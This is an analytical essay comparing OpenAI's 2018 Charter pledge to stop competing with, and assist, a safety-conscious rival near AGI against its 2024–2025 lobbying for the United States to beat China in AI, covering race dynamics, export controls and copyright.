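# OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing and its later call for the United States to win the AI race

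## What are the two positions, and who is OpenAI?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its chatbot ChatGPT. In April 2018, while it was still a nonprofit laboratory, it published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI promised there that, under certain conditions, it would stop trying to build artificial general intelligence itself and help a competitor succeed. In 2024 and 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its policy staff urged the United States government to keep the country ahead of China in AI. Both positions rest on a fear of what happens if the race to develop AI goes badly.

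### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

A group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, among them Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud division, committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. They intended to publish their research and share any patents. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders therefore wanted OpenAI to be among the leaders from the beginning, and they relied on its nonprofit form to hold it to that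 priority.

Within three years the budget looked too small. OpenAI's main competitors belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses, so they did not have to pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, the biggest initial donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI cited a conflict of interest with his car company, Tesla, which was becoming more interested in AI. In its Charter, published the same year, OpenAI said that it expected to need "substantial resources".

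On 11 March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise such sums while serving its mission. It therefore set up the new arm as a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later explained that without a limit on returns, it might have an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their financial stake. The 2019 announcement repeated the 2018 promise as a willingness to merge with another organisation, even if investors then received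 little or nothing.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer, which Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called petty cash compared with what the company would need. By 2024 Microsoft's investment had passed $13 billion, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability. Investors put in another $6.6 billion late that year on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without profit caps. OpenAI did so in October 2025, splitting into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must consider interests beyond those of shareholders.

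### AGI, frontier models and what they cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns performance at work, not consciousness or resemblance to human thinking. "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to direct each step, while "most" leaves room for occupations in which people remain better. OpenAI does not specify a test, who would judge the result, or whether physical work counts. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about how far away AGI is, which matters because OpenAI's promise depends on someone being close to it. OpenAI's more recent statements also use the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability.

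A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. The frontier moves, so a model that led the field two years ago may be cheap and ordinary today. OpenAI's American competitors at or near the frontier include Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China's best-known developer is DeepSeek. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in the company's March 2025 submission to the White House that DeepSeek's R1 model was at best on par with several American models.

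The same submission contains a short account of why frontier models cost so much. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through many thousands of specialised chips; people in the field call the computing power that this takes "compute". Running the finished model for its users takes more. The intelligence of a model, Lehane wrote, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. Written as a formula:

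capability ≈ k × log(resources)

Here k is a constant. Raising resources from R₁ to R₂ adds k × log(R₂/R₁) to capability, so the gain depends on the ratio of the two budgets, not their difference. For illustration, if going from $10 million to $100 million produces a certain improvement, getting the same improvement again requires $1 billion, and a third time $10 billion. OpenAI thinks these increasingly expensive steps are worth paying for because it believes their economic value grows even faster than their cost. OpenAI was asking the government for help with infrastructure when it stated the rule, and the rule gives no unit for "intelligence", so it is better read as a rule of thumb than as a law.

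Falling prices also give developers a reason to keep investing. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that the price per token (a word or a piece of one) dropped about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024. Customers benefit, but if a developer stops investing, its best product soon becomes a cheap commodity. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledged that the resulting spending looks strange from outside, describing it as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small."

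### The two positions

OpenAI's 2018 position was a promise about its own conduct, made in its Charter. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety work. It wrote that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI before OpenAI did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is the stop-and-assist pledge. Its trigger is the condition that would bring it into effect, and OpenAI's example was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge fits the Charter's definition of success, because OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. The pledge left OpenAI free to compete until the trigger was met, and OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy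 alone would not give it enough influence over the outcome.

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI called on the American government to help the United States lead in AI. In a *Washington Post* article of 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments use to entrench their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) summarised the steps he wanted, from tighter security to many more data centres and power plants. The day before the article appeared, Altman told Axios (2024) that he did not see enough seriousness about the matter in Washington. In March 2025, Lehane wrote that the administration's plan for AI should "ensure that American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Race-to-lead advocacy here means this kind of argument and the lobbying that goes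 with it.

### A race between developers and a race between states

The word "race" refers to two kinds of competition here. In a race between developers, companies or laboratories compete to build the most capable AI first, and also compete for customers, investors and researchers. The Charter is about this kind of race, and in it OpenAI calls the competitors "projects" and mentions no country. In a race between states, countries compete for economic and military strength. Altman's article is about this second kind. In the passages that OODA Loop (2024) reproduced, he recalled Vladimir Putin's warning that the country that won in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and he pointed to China's stated ambition of leading the field by 2030.

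The race between AI developers and the race between the United States and China can change independently. Suppose two American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory are competing, and one of the American laboratories is close to AGI. If the other American laboratory stops and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the race between developers loses a competitor, while the position of the United States against China is unchanged or perhaps better. If the Chinese laboratory is the one close to AGI, stopping to assist it would help the country that Altman wanted Washington to beat. The United States could also increase its lead over China while its own companies compete more fiercely with one another.

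A company can decide on its own to leave a race between developers, as OpenAI promised it would, but ending a race between states would take an understanding between governments. Governments also have their own tools for competing, such as export controls on advanced chips.

Still, each contest affects the other, because countries compete through the same companies that compete as developers. Lehane cited the race between countries when he argued against state-level AI laws, which he said would burden American companies and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. OpenAI has since distinguished between commercial and national competition itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, discuss AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, which they describe as overlapping. They write that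 commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

### How a race wears down precautions

Precautions take time, and competitors can use that time to catch up. For example, a developer may want to check whether a new model helps people build weapons, or to delay further training until researchers understand why a model misbehaves.

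Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, and proper safety testing takes two months. If both companies test, A finishes first by a month. If only A tests, B finishes first by a month. If only B tests, A finishes first by three months. If neither tests, A finishes first by a month, just as it would if both had tested. A company that cares mostly about coming first has a reason to skip the tests whether it is ahead or behind, because A cannot otherwise be sure of keeping its lead and B has no other way to win. So both skip them, and A still finishes first by a month, but without either company having done the safety testing. The situation resembles what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each side separately leave both worse off.

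With a six-month lead, A could have spent its two months on testing and still come first. The safety margin is the part of a lead that the leader can spend on precautions without losing first place. It shrinks as the nearest competitor catches up and grows if that competitor drops out, as it would under the stop-and-assist pledge. Similarly, a government has less room to require its companies to slow down for safety if it believes its country's lead over a foreign rival is small, as Lehane described America's in 2025.

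The example simplifies by assuming that only first place counts, that the harm from an untested model falls mainly on other people, and that neither company can check what the other is doing. In practice, customers may avoid an unreliable product, and a court may make a careless developer pay damages. Competing can also help with safety. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and a laboratory that had dropped out would not have such models to study. Whether competitors can see each other's precautions probably matters most, because A has much less reason to skip the tests if it knows that B is running them.

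OpenAI says it has felt this pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said in November 2026 that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September had come at a "real competitive cost". A company that wants industry-wide standards has an interest in stressing that disadvantage. Still, OpenAI did pause, so companies can take precautions despite competition, though doing so puts them at a disadvantage, especially when rivals are close behind.

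### Timeline

| Date | Document or event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI defines AGI and makes the stop-and-assist pledge |
| 25 July 2024 | Altman's article in the *Washington Post* | Altman calls for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI |
| 13 March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Lehane proposes policies to keep American AI ahead of China's |
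| October 2025 | Restructuring | OpenAI splits into the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles* | Altman sets out five principles, without the stop-and-assist pledge |
| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |

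## What exactly did OpenAI promise in 2018?

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and start assisting is three sentences long and appears under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI offered its help to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter defines only one of the pledge's terms, AGI, so the promise depends heavily on how one reads the others.

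### Whom OpenAI would help

OpenAI wrote only "project", so the plain wording could include a government programme or a foreign company. Altman had thought about AI on the scale of a government programme before OpenAI existed, when he asked in an email whether the start-up investor Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American government's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over OpenAI's nonprofit status, quotes the email in *An Open Letter*.

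The project must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious. "Aligned" usually describes an AI system whose goals match what people want, but here it describes an organisation. OpenAI did not say whose values the project had to share. It probably meant its own, and the Charter states some of them, including that AGI should benefit everyone and that nobody should use it to "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". "Safety-conscious" is even vaguer, because a laboratory can worry about safety a good deal and still handle it badly, and OpenAI listed no tests or audits that a rival would have to pass.

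Whether a state project qualified would therefore depend on its values and its caution. OpenAI could argue that an authoritarian government's programme does not qualify, because AGI in that government's hands would concentrate power. A secret American military programme might be ruled out for the same reason. Limiting the pledge to American projects would be hard to reconcile with the Charter, in which OpenAI also wrote that it wanted "a global community working together". The US government might forbid an American company to transfer its technology to a foreign one, a possibility that OpenAI did not address.

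OpenAI also did not say who would judge whether the leading project was careful enough. Since OpenAI would be the one to stop, the decision falls to OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer because it may go on competing if its managers conclude that the other project is careless. The company structure adopted in 2019 partly addressed this problem. When investors' interests conflicted with the nonprofit's mission, only board members without a financial stake could vote, and a merger that wiped out investors' returns would presumably have counted as such a conflict. But the rule covered only financial interests, so it could not correct for a sincere belief that OpenAI was the more trustworthy laboratory.

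OpenAI's founders did distrust their main rival, Google's laboratory DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's published replies, includes a September 2017 letter to Musk from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist. They wrote that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Four months later Musk wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". The founders thus did not trust the leader of the project most likely to come close to AGI before OpenAI. They might have concluded that DeepMind failed the pledge's test of values, in which case the pledge would not have applied to the race they were in.

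The condition also means that OpenAI promised nothing if the leading project is reckless. OpenAI may then keep racing, although a race against a reckless competitor is probably the most dangerous kind. It had a good reason for the condition, because standing aside helps only if the leader uses the extra time for precautions. If the leader would skip its tests anyway, OpenAI's withdrawal would only make the leader more likely to win. But with this condition, the pledge could ease a race only between laboratories that already think well of each other.

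### How close, and by whose estimate

OpenAI objected to a race in "late-stage AGI development", not to all competition, and it did not say how to tell when the late stage had begun. Its example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", helps a little. Under that example, whether a rival is close enough depends on a forecast, so the rival need not have built anything extraordinary yet.

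Some arithmetic shows how demanding the example is. Suppose a project has the same chance p of succeeding in any one year. Its chance of succeeding within two years is then

1 − (1 − p)²

and this exceeds one half once p is above roughly 29%. Compare what OpenAI's founders believed at the time. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. If a listener understood this as an even chance over the decade, at a constant rate, the chance for any given two years would be about 13%, and that figure would cover every laboratory in the world together. The condition looked some way off even to optimists, and the promise cost OpenAI little in the short run.

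But such estimates can change quickly. Later in April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that the company's program for playing the video game Dota had improved so sharply that some staff now feared AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Forecasts that change with a program's results in a video game are a shaky basis for deciding to stop competing, and OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count or how large a majority would have to agree.

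"Success" is also ambiguous. If it means building AGI within two years, two laboratories could each have a 60% chance, and OpenAI did not say which it would then assist. If it means building AGI first, at most one laboratory can have a better-than-even chance. Four equally matched projects, one of which was certain to succeed within two years, would each have a 25% chance of coming first. On this reading, a crowded race, the kind OpenAI feared, might never meet the example condition.

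The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. They can mean that the other project comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, in which case OpenAI owes nothing once it is itself near AGI, even if a rival then catches up or overtakes it. They can also mean that the other project comes close before OpenAI has built AGI, which would cover a close race. The grammar allows either reading, but the stated purpose favours the second, since a close race leaves the least time for precautions. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, described the clause as applying when other firms come "closer" to safely building AGI. OpenAI did not use that wording, under which any rival with a lead could qualify, however far both were from AGI.

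OpenAI used the firm verb "commit" for its promise to stop competing and assist, but it gave the triggering condition only as an example, writing that a "typical" one "might" be the one it described. It could act on a weaker forecast or wait for a stronger one. Showing that a rival had a 55% chance of success would therefore not prove a breach, though OpenAI would have to explain why a case it had called typical did not count.

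Judging any of this requires evidence about what goes on inside a competitor. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own traditional publishing. If other laboratories also published less, OpenAI would know least about a rival's progress and precautions in the last years before AGI, when it would most need to know. It did not promise to ask rivals for access, or to give them any.

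### What stopping and assisting would involve

OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with" another project could mean closing down its own attempt to build AGI, or only declining to race against that project. The difference hardly mattered in 2018, because OpenAI was a research laboratory with no significant products. In March 2019 it still said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". The promise is less clear for a company that sells a chatbot, which could stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has, or could argue that selling them is competition too. OpenAI also did not say how long it would stop competing, or whether it could start again if the other project failed or became careless.

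The benefit of OpenAI stopping depends on how close the other competitors are. Suppose the leading project is one month ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of the next laboratory. If OpenAI drops out, the leader's safety margin grows from one month to three. If the next laboratory were instead five weeks behind the leader, the margin would grow by only about a week. A pledge by one company works best when that company is the only serious challenger, as OpenAI may have hoped to be in a field that Google dominated.

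The promise to assist is more unusual than the promise to stop competing, because a company that only stops competing does not give its rival any new resources. OpenAI could lend its researchers, though it could not force them to go. It could hand over computing power, if its contracts with suppliers allowed that. It could share model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let the other project run the model. The easiest help to give would be safety research, which OpenAI already intended to share.

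These kinds of help do not all serve the purpose of the pledge. Extra computing power or a strong model might bring the leader to AGI sooner, leaving less time for precautions unless the leader used its larger lead to take them. Safety researchers would let the leader do more testing in the time it had. OpenAI did not distinguish between these kinds of help, so a company could fulfill the promise as worded by speeding up the final stage of development, which OpenAI had worried about.

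OpenAI came closest to specifying the help in its 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, where Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization". A merger is more definite than "start assisting", and in 2019 it would have meant moving around 100 people into another organisation. But "willing" is weaker than "commit", and the sentence omits the Charter's conditions that the other organisation be safety-conscious and close to AGI. Brockman and Sutskever referred readers to the Charter, so they may have meant only to summarise it, but someone who read only the announcement would think OpenAI was generally open to mergers.

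A merger also needs consent from people other than the two laboratories' managers. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, kept notes on the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, Amodei made the "merge and assist" clause his top safety demand, then learned as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The account is second-hand and rests on the notes of a man who became a rival. If it is accurate, an investor could block the form of assistance that OpenAI had publicly named.

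OpenAI said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements." These make sense for a situation nobody could foresee in detail, and they would let OpenAI attach terms to its help, such as a guarantee that the benefits of AGI reach everyone. They also make the promise depend on a deal. The other project may not want OpenAI's staff, may refuse its terms, or may suspect that a competitor offering help wants to see its work. OpenAI did not say whether it would still stop competing if the talks failed, though it could do so without anyone else's agreement.

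### The wish to lead

The Charter also set goals that might seem surprising for a company prepared to step aside. OpenAI would stay at the cutting edge and "strive to lead", though only in areas that matched its mission and expertise. The hope of building AI before anyone else was older than the company. In the email that proposed a Manhattan Project, Altman had written that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

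OpenAI connected this ambition to the pledge by defining success to include helping another laboratory succeed. Not For Private Gain (2025) concludes in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* that, because OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI is safe and benefits humanity rather than to build it, the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete.

The sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" supports that view. A fiduciary duty is an obligation, like a trustee's, to put someone else's interests before one's own. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, and would have trouble justifying giving the business to a competitor. OpenAI had no shareholders in April 2018, so it could make the promise without taking anything from them. "Primary" suggests that there would be other duties, and OpenAI acknowledged them when it promised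 to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders".

In practice, staying near the lead and being willing to stop competing can support each other. A laboratory far behind the leader gives up little by stopping and has little help to offer. A laboratory at the frontier could have won, so its promise to stop means more. It can also give the leader months of extra time, good researchers and expensive equipment, and can ask for something in return.

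But OpenAI's effort to stay at the frontier creates some of the pressure that the pledge is supposed to relieve. Its entry into the field gave every other laboratory one more competitor, and leaving at the last stage would remove only the pressure it had added. To reach the frontier, OpenAI must also hire researchers who want to build AGI and persuade investors that it will, and the closer AGI gets, the more they all lose if OpenAI stops competing. OpenAI anticipated the financial side of this problem in its pledge but promised only to be diligent about it.

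OpenAI promised to stop competing only if it was behind. The Charter did not commit it to using a lead to slow down. OpenAI did commit to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, but it did not specify a speed. While it was ahead, it could therefore pursue safety research and try to keep its lead without contradiction. Formal models of races can help assess whether such a pledge makes anyone safer.

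The promise not to "unduly concentrate power" is also in tension with the pledge. If the second-best laboratory joins the best one, the combined organisation has more talent, more computers and fewer rivals, which makes a race less likely but domination by one group more likely. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had feared domination by Musk as well as by Hassabis, and they objected to a company structure that gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The word "unduly" left OpenAI some room, but OpenAI did not explain how much concentration it would accept for the sake of extra time. Someone who fears an AGI dictatorship more than a careless race could reasonably oppose the pledge on the Charter's own grounds.

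By 2018 OpenAI was also promising less cooperation than it had at its founding. In 2016 it wrote in a tax filing that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", according to Simon Willison, a software developer who looked up its mission statements. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety concerns to reduce how much research it published and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Tesla, raised a competitive reason in January 2018, when he warned Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might be helping it "for free" by publishing its results.

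### How OpenAI came to write the Charter

OpenAI issued the Charter without naming any authors. It said the document reflected a strategy refined over two years, with comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. The surviving emails give a partial account of the Charter's origins and show that it was written while OpenAI was arguing about money and control.

In 2017 the founders negotiated over turning the nonprofit into a company. According to OpenAI, which published its account to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, he wanted majority ownership and full control, and walked away when he did not get them. The September letter from Brockman and Sutskever, which became public through the court, confirms that they refused him control. The founders then returned to the nonprofit, without a clear idea of how to pay for it.

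On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk forwarded the count with his remark about certain failure and demanded "immediate and dramatic action". Brockman replied the same evening that he wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020, and to build its own hardware and a very large data centre.

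In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and should put more work into safety, give the government advice it could trust, and provide public goods to other researchers. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, borrowing a Cold War slogan for the view that life under Communism was preferable to nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI.

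Two months later, the draft Charter included the duty to humanity, the public goods and the fear of a race, sometimes in nearly the same words. Brockman's email is good evidence of the motive, though OpenAI chose to release it during its dispute with Musk. It is weaker evidence for the pledge, because Brockman did not propose helping a rival. He recommended the outlook partly for its effect on OpenAI's reputation. This does not show that he was insincere, but it suggests that the founders saw restraint as a way to compete with Google for trust when they could not match its spending.

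The idea of assisting the leader may have come from Amodei. Tech Brew reports that his more than 200 pages of notes show that he argued for the clause. They do not establish that he wrote it or that nobody else had the idea.

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk the draft, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied 51 minutes later: "Sounds fine". OpenAI published the draft's pledge unchanged apart from a hyphen and a numeral, but it did change the definition of AGI. In the draft, AGI meant systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work, and OpenAI removed "creative" before publication. A system that surpassed people in design, writing and research but could do little routine or physical work might have met the draft definition and would more easily fall short of the final one. The edit therefore probably delayed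 the point at which a rival "comes close". The emails contain no reason for the change.

Altman was raising money during the same weeks. On 25 March Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on an investment by four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their stake. The Charter's sentence about substantial resources and conflicts of interest was therefore more than a general precaution, since OpenAI was already looking for investors whose interests might conflict with its mission.

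### How people received it

The pledge seems to have attracted little public attention in 2018. On a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, one reader welcomed the Charter as sincere and important and wondered why nobody else there had mentioned it.

The Charter became better known in February 2020, when the journalist Karen Hao published a report on OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*, based on three days in its office and nearly three dozen interviews. She found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI professed in public and how it worked in private, and concluded that competitiveness and the pressure for funding had eroded its early ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. The Next Web (2020), in *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits*, described the Charter as having acquired a "quasi-religious quality" inside the company.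 Hao was writing after Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so her report shows how the company treated the Charter two years on, and is a poor guide to what OpenAI intended in 2018.

Some readers thought Hao was unfair. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion among members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about risks from AI, one participant cited the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, an earlier critic of OpenAI. Kambhampati found that the article had the tone of an attack without any revelation to justify it. Another participant thought Hao had a point about openness, because the name OpenAI would always lead people to expect open research, and most people had not noticed that the Charter said otherwise. The participants also discussed hype, journalism and overwork, but nobody mentioned the promise to stop competing.

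## What did OpenAI say about racing China in 2024 and 2025?

Between July 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI argued for American leadership in AI in a newspaper article, several policy papers, two submissions to the White House and testimony to the Senate. Its warning about authoritarian AI changed little, but its list of requests to the government grew longer and more specific.

### Altman's article of July 2024

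In a passage of his *Washington Post* article that Ma quoted, Altman wrote that there was "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI. He said the United States was ahead, but authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. If they succeeded, he warned, they would make companies in America and elsewhere hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. He credited the American lead to a political system that had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build.

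These are reasons to fear an authoritarian lead, but they do not show that only two futures are possible. Several countries could build comparable systems without any of them dominating, or governments could agree on limits. Altman allowed for some agreement in the last of his four recommendations.

Altman first recommended that companies and the government work together on better defences for data centres, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. He also wanted data centres and power plants, which he compared to the early fibre-optic cables that had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. Under "commercial diplomacy", he wanted clear rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips, training data and code could go into data centres abroad.

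The fourth recommendation was about global norms. According to Axios, Altman recalled his earlier idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities in its member states, including China and Russia. He also suggested ICANN as a model. The US government set up ICANN in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the internet, and it coordinates domain names but has no inspectors. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would be of little use without China, so Altman was not asking only for an American victory. But he did not choose between the two models, though he called the choice important, and he wrote that the "bottom line" was the lead that democratic AI already had.

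In the interview with Axios, he said state governments must also do more to provide power, water, manufacturing and data centres. He said OpenAI would work with whoever won that November's presidential election.

### From national security to an economic programme

On 24 October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. OpenAI (2024) welcomed it the same day, writing that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development" and agreeing that American leadership required more chips, electricity and data centres. OpenAI did not name China or ask for new laws or money. It wrote mostly about limits on its own work. Its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and its policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed project. Its example projects were modest, such as helping DARPA, the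 Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence and reducing paperwork at the US Agency for International Development.

The next month, OpenAI presented China as a competitor for investment. In a paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2024) estimated that $175 billion was sitting in global funds, and argued that American-backed projects could attract it before it went to "China-backed projects that limit people's access to AI". OpenAI repeated the figure in *AI in America* (2025), subtitled the Economic Blueprint, which it published on 13 January, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration. It now warned that if the United States did not attract the money, the funds would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence around the world. That conclusion assumes that money which does not go to America goes to China, but investors could also build in Europe, Japan or the Gulf states, or put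 their money into something other than AI.

In the Blueprint, OpenAI named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to "winning on AI" and called the contest "a race America can and must win". Lehane's foreword compares AI with the car. An 1865 British law required someone to carry a red flag ahead of every car and limited cars to four miles per hour, whereas American officials built roads, and the United States came to dominate the industry. The comparison illustrates how early regulation can hold back an industry, but it does not address the fear OpenAI had expressed in 2018, because a badly built car endangers only the people near it.

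OpenAI asked the government to:

- create a voluntary programme for testing frontier models, and exempt participating companies from state rules on the same risks;
- let companies share frontier models with allies, and limit exports to "adversary nations";
- ensure that AI could learn from publicly available information;
- set up "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits for power plants and other infrastructure;
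- form a compact with allies to compete with China's infrastructure alliances;
- provide "federal backstops" for large projects, including promises to buy what they produced, which make it easier for a builder to borrow.

The Blueprint also said that AI companies should label AI-generated images and sound, help prevent the creation of child sexual abuse material, and supply computing power to public universities. It was more military in tone than the October statement. OpenAI named the weapons maker Anduril as a partner and listed protecting American troops from drones as one use of its tools.

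### The March 2025 submission

Soon after taking office, Trump issued an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" global dominance in AI, and his Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for proposals for an action plan. Lehane opened OpenAI's reply of 13 March with a quotation from the order. He wrote that the American AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it, and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He cited DeepSeek's recently released R1 model as evidence.

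Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. The Chinese government could quickly direct data, energy, engineers and money to AI. Through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of loans and construction abroad, it could press other countries into using Chinese systems. China could also benefit from American state laws and from copyright rules in democracies, because these would restrict American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. He responded with five groups of proposals.

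State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. Lehane proposed a framework under the Department of Commerce, perhaps a redesigned version of the government's AI Safety Institute, through which companies could share information about risks and test models at secure federal sites. The government would also examine foreign models for hidden back doors. Participation would be "purely voluntary and optional", and companies that took part would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such a rule, he cited SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

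Lehane's argument that state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies is plausible, but it does not show that state rules are the problem, because it applies equally to a federal safety law. His other complaint, that companies would face different rules in different states, is a better argument for replacing state laws with one national standard. But Lehane did not propose a binding standard. Under his proposal, a company could have exchanged compulsory state rules for a voluntary federal programme.

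Two months earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and abolish the caps. China and a few countries aligned with it would remain in the bottom tier, without access to American AI. He also suggested extending the existing ban on selling advanced chips to China to cover chips for running models on a large scale, and coordinating a global ban on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

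Lehane described the aim in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that preferred "democratic rails", and he wanted the government to help as many of them as possible to commit. This is fairly closely connected to competition with China, because a country that builds its public services on one supplier's technology cannot easily switch. But "democratic" is loosely defined. Lehane would admit American allies to the top tier alongside countries committed to democratic principles for AI, which suggests that an undemocratic ally could qualify.

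### The copyright argument

Lehane made his most dramatic claim about copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission, especially uses that turn the work into something new. OpenAI maintained that training a model qualifies because the model learns patterns from the works and does not reproduce them for the public. In March 2025 it was unclear whether courts would agree, and OpenAI was defending lawsuits from authors and publishers, including the *New York Times*.

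Lehane argued that the Chinese government would make sure its developers had all the data they wanted, copyrighted or not, and that this would improve their models. If American companies had to do without fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses". He concluded that applying fair use to AI was a matter of national security. He also thought that restricting American companies would do little for writers and artists, since Chinese developers probably had their work already.

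The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Without fair use, American companies could still buy licences, use works whose copyright had expired and train on material that its owners made freely available. That would cost more and take longer, and some owners would refuse, but Lehane did not estimate how much worse the resulting models would be. Other inputs matter too. In January, OpenAI had named chips, energy and talent alongside data, and a country with better chips might stay ahead with somewhat less data. The point about writers and artists is also incomplete, because they would benefit from an American company's licence fees even if Chinese companies paid nothing.

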